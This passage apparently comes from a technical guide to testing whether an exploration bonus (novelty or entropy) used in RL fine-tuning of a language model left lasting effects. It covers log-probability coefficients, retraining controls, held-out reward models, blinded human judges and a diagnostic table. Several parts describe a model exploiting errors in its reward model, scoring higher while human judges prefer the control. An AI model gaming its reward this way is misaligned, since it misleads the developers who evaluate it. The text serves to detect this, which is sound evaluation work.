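- **The choice of responses.** Responses sampled only from the tested model over-represent what it came to favour. A fixed pool drawn from the reference, control and tested models avoids this, as long as the developer calculates every model's probability for every response.
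- **A bonus that changed.** By the end of training, a novelty predictor may find almost nothing novel. The developer needs a saved copy from the time when the bonus was strong.
- **A reset reference.** If a model trained with the bonus became the new reference, b can be zero against that reference and 1/β against the original one. The test should use the original.

An entropy bonus needs a different equation, because −log π would then appear on both sides. At the optimum with entropy weight α, the log-ratio contains the term

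$$-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The developer can replace B in the equation with log π_ref. At the optimum, the coefficient of log π_ref is zero without an entropy bonus, and −0.5 if α equals β.

A coefficient of zero does not rule out every leftover effect. The agent may have learned a tone that many novel responses happened to share, and may now use it in responses that would have earned no bonus. If the bonus led the agent to an error in the reward model, exploiting that error raises the base score, so the effect appears in a rather than b.

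### Training on without the bonus

A leftover effect may disappear with more training. To find out, the developer can continue training the tested model and a control on the base reward alone, and measure whether the gap between them closes. This test is also a proposal. Both models need the same reward model, the same reference policy and a fresh optimiser state. With a second control, the developer can measure how far apart two models trained without a bonus remain.

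If the gap shrinks to the usual distance between controls, recovery was just slow. If it stays open, the developer may have stopped too early. In the earlier two-action example, an action that starts at a probability of 1 per cent has reached only 2.1 per cent halfway through the time it needs to reach 50 per cent, so a graph of the probability would look almost flat. The log-odds are a better measure of progress because they show movement much sooner. Without a KL penalty, however, a gap between equally good policies may never close.

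If the gap between the model and the control persists, the developer can look for the cause by briefly fine-tuning the model on the control's responses, then resuming training on the base reward. If the model keeps the new behaviour, it had probably stopped sampling that behaviour and could not find it again. If it drifts back to its old behaviour, the current objective favours that behaviour, and the developer should check the reference policy and the reward model. If it cannot learn the control's behaviour, its network may have lost plasticity.

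When people labelled new comparisons during training, the tested model and the control may also have different reward models. Training a fresh copy of the original model on each reward model isolates the effect of that difference, since neither copy has ever had a bonus. This takes a lot of compute, but continued training under a single reward model cannot isolate the effect.

### Scoring with an outside judge

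People may prefer the control to a model that matches it on the base reward, because the reward model only estimates their preferences. Bahrpeyma therefore recommends evaluating on held-out data and using several reward models together.

A held-out reward model should be trained on comparisons that weren't used to train the original, and preferably start from a different pretrained network, because otherwise the two may share errors. In an earlier calculation, a novelty bonus raised the average base score by 0.10 because the agent produced more responses that the original model overrated, though they were no better than the rest. A held-out model with independent errors would show no gain. If its errors had the same spread as the original's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, it would show a false gain of 0.05.

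Human judges avoid the reward model's errors, though they make others. They should see one response from the tested model and one from the control, in random order and without labels. The responses should be ordinary samples, not the highest-scoring of ten under the reward model. Detecting a win rate of 55 per cent takes about 780 comparisons. The earlier GPT-4 test of summaries from the curiosity-trained model used only 50, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Judges who skim may also miss invented details, so some judges should check each claim against the source text.

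The comparison is most informative when the base reward and outside judges disagree. If the tested model scores higher than the control on the base reward but outside judges prefer the control, the tested model is probably exploiting an error in the reward model and will tend to get worse with further training against it.

### Matching results to causes

The table lists the most likely cause of each pattern, and more than one row can apply to the same model. A "gap" is a difference from the control larger than the usual difference between two controls.

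| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus weight is above zero and b is close to w/β | The bonus is still on and shifts the optimum | Remove it, or use a form that preserves the optimum |
| There is a gap, and it closes with further training | Slow recovery | Train for longer before release |
| Base scores are equal, behaviour differs, and there is no KL penalty | The bonus chose between equally good policies | Ask judges whether the difference matters |
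| b is zero against the latest reference but positive against the original | A reference reset preserved the bonus | Train again with the original reference |
| The gap stays open, but closes for good after fine-tuning on the control's responses | The model had stopped sampling the better behaviour | Renew exploration or keep the fine-tuned version |
| The model cannot learn the control's behaviour even from examples | Loss of plasticity | Reset some layers, or restart from an earlier model |
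| Fresh models trained on the two reward models behave differently | The bonus changed the preference data | Collect comparisons where the reward models disagree |
| The base score is higher than the control's, but outside judges prefer the control | The model exploits an error in the reward model | Correct the reward model and restart from the original model |
| The model differs from controls no more than they differ from each other | No effect large enough for the test to detect | Report the smallest effect the test could have found |
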